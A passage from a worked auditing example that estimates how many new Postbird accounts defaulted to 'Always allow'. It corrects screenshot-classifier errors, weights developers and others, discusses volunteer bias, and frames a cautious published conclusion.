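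The configuration file in Postbird's desktop app sets the default to "ask" but lets Postbird's servers override it. The override is consistent with a staged release or an experiment, but it doesn't show that Postbird is running either.

The auditor then asks for screenshots from people who opened an account that month and believe they have never changed the setting. A thousand volunteers respond, 800 of them developers. A program reads the screenshots and flags 339 (33.9%) as "Always allow". The auditor checks the program on 200 other screenshots, half of them showing "Always allow", and finds that it has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

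| Group | Flagged | After correcting errors | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 312 of 800 (39%) | 40% | 30% |
| Others | 27 of 200 (13.5%) | 10% | 70% |
| All, weighted | | 19% | 100% |

The corrections and weights reduce the estimate from 33.9% to 19%. The 95% interval is 13% to 25%, which accounts for the sizes of the sample and the validation check but not for people's reasons for volunteering. Some have probably forgotten that they changed the setting, and people annoyed by it may have been more willing to respond, so the true share could well be lower.

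Averaging the 15% from the test accounts with the 19% from the volunteers would be a mistake, because they measure different things. The test accounts show the setting on the first day, while the volunteers' accounts show the current setting of people who think they never changed it. Both sources still support the original claim, and because they have different weaknesses, together they corroborate it. They don't measure the share of all accounts, because neither group was a probability sample.

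When the auditor contacts Postbird, the company replies that it gave "Always allow" to 15% of new accounts that month as an experiment. Both intervals contain that figure. If Postbird lets an outsider check the count against its records, the auditor can call the share measured. Otherwise, the auditor would publish this conclusion: "We corroborated that some new individual accounts on Postbird's US web app started with sending set to 'Always allow', contrary to its help page. The share of accounts, which Postbird puts at 15%, is not measured, but our evidence is compatible with that figure."
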